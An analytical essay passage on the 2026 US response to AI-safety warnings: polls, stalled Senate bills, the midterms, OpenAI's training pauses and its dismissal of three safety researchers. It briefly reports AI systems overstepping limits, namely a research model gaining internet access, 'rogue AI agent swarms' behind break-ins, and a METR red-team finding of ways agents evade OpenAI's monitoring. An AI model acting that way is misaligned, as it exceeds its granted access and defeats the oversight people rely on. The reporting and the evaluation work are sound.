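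The other figures describe opinion in September and do not show whether it changed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Reuters poll, 55% called a slowdown good and 13% called it bad.

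Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. Americans could support a slowdown without trusting the executives who proposed it, so the executives' credibility may have mattered less than their confirmation that a slower pace was possible. The warnings did get attention, since 69% of respondents in the Reuters poll had followed the news about companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

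### Bills in Congress

Congress reacted to the warnings within days. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Coxon had resigned only two days earlier, so the senators must have started work on it before he left. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were again divided over how far the bill should go.

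*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a plan that would have required companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The main negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar duty of care in 2024. But part of the Senate plan would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, so a weak final version could have loosened restraints in states such as California and New York.

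| Proposal | Main content | In progress before 8 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks, with federal power to block models | Almost certainly |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Yes |
| Lieu and Moran | A human-activated "kill switch" in AI systems | Yes |
| Trahan and Obernolte | General AI regulation, called the Frontier Act | Yes |
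| Sanders and Casar | Ban on superintelligence and a new federal agency | Yes, as a plan |

Most of the bills that gained attention in September were older than the resignation. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced theirs in 2025. In mid-September they asked congressional leaders for a vote, citing the break-ins. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. In that passage they relied on what AI had already done rather than on a researcher's prediction, though they may have chosen this argument because it would sound less speculative than extinction.

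Bernie Sanders made more use of the builders' words. After Coxon resigned, Sanders told the public that "the very people building this technology" admitted that it could threaten humanity. On 23 September, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create an agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders was already pushing for a pause and a ban by 3 September, so Coxon gave him a better argument for a plan he already had. The bill might have made the Senate negotiators' plan look moderate, as the theory of radical flanks predicts, but it did not save their talks.

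Republican leaders had the votes, and the schedule favoured them because the House was due to meet for only four more days between the resignation and the election. It used one of those days to pass its bill on data centres' electricity costs. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". A day later President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. If warnings are more credible when they could hurt the people who give them, that risk should have made the executives more believable, but Trump treated it as a reason for suspicion.

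Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass a narrower bill without a formal vote. It would have required a kill switch controlled by AI companies, not the government. He told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). By 29 September the main Senate talks had stalled. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on a bill and any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

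Anthropic also asked for less in its draft legislation than in public. On the day of Amodei's essay, its public policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that could block the most advanced models if they proved unsafe. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government would have had to show a court that a model's risk was imminent and catastrophic before blocking it. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The episode supports the pre-emption thesis better than anything the executives said on 12 September, although Anthropic may have judged that a stronger bill could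 not pass.

### The election and the new Congress

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November and take over in January 2027. Sanders said afterwards that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country, but that doesn't mean it decided the result. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and the clearest AI-related votes that day were local ones about data centres rather than AI safety.

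The result matters for AI law mainly because Johnson will no longer control which bills the House considers. Democrats told Solender before the election that they would take up AI legislation in 2027 if they won. Most legislation still needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

In early December the safety bills were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Two Democrats and a Republican were forming a House group on AI safety. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan proposed a joint committee modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative, doubted that any of this would restrain the industry, arguing that technology executives write the rules that govern them and pay for politicians' campaigns.

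### OpenAI's pauses and dismissals

Companies could act without Congress, and OpenAI paused some of its work twice. It announced the first pause on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). For two weeks it halted some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The pause came three weeks before Coxon resigned, so his warning cannot have caused it. The summer's incidents are a much better explanation, though the employees' letter may have contributed.

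In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause started 12 days after the resignation and eight days after Altman had endorsed a slower pace, so the timing is consistent with the warnings having had an effect. But *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a more immediate cause: a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Altman's statement may have made it harder for the company to carry on as usual after such an incident, but there is no direct evidence of this.

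The 11-day pause delayed OpenAI's work but did not end it, and the company changed its practices before or after resuming. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These are changes in norms, but OpenAI wrote the rules for itself and can relax them.

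On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, but he said talking to METR was his job. The three feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, silence from OpenAI's staff is now weaker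 evidence that the staff have no safety concerns.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company may have good reasons to protect secrets even from a trusted evaluator. But the dispute came less than a month after Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and that promise means little if staff are afraid to talk to them. Such access can be useful. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reports that two outside researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when their work began, though it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

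### What the warnings, the incidents and the election each changed

The insiders' warnings caused most of the attention that AI safety received in September. Dozens of members of Congress called for action within three days of the resignation, although the break-ins had been public for weeks. The warnings probably also led four rival executives to speak on the same day. They may have strengthened the norm of allowing outside evaluators inside AI companies, but the promises are recent and OpenAI was already working with METR.

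The break-ins probably did more than Coxon's warning to change how companies worked. OpenAI's first pause came before his warning, and a new incident led to the second. The break-ins also gave Hawley and Blumenthal their main argument for a vote. Both pauses would probably still have happened if Coxon had not resigned, and most of the bills would still have existed. If there had been no break-ins, he would have been one more researcher leaving with a frightening forecast, and his colleagues would have had less evidence to cite in his support.

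The election may matter more for federal regulation than the warnings or the break-ins, because it changed who decides what Congress votes on. By early December, however, it had produced plans but no law. The warnings also had not deterred investors from funding Anthropic, which raised about $81 billion on 19 November in the largest public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Three months after Coxon gave up his shares, his resignation from the company had not led to a binding federal rule.
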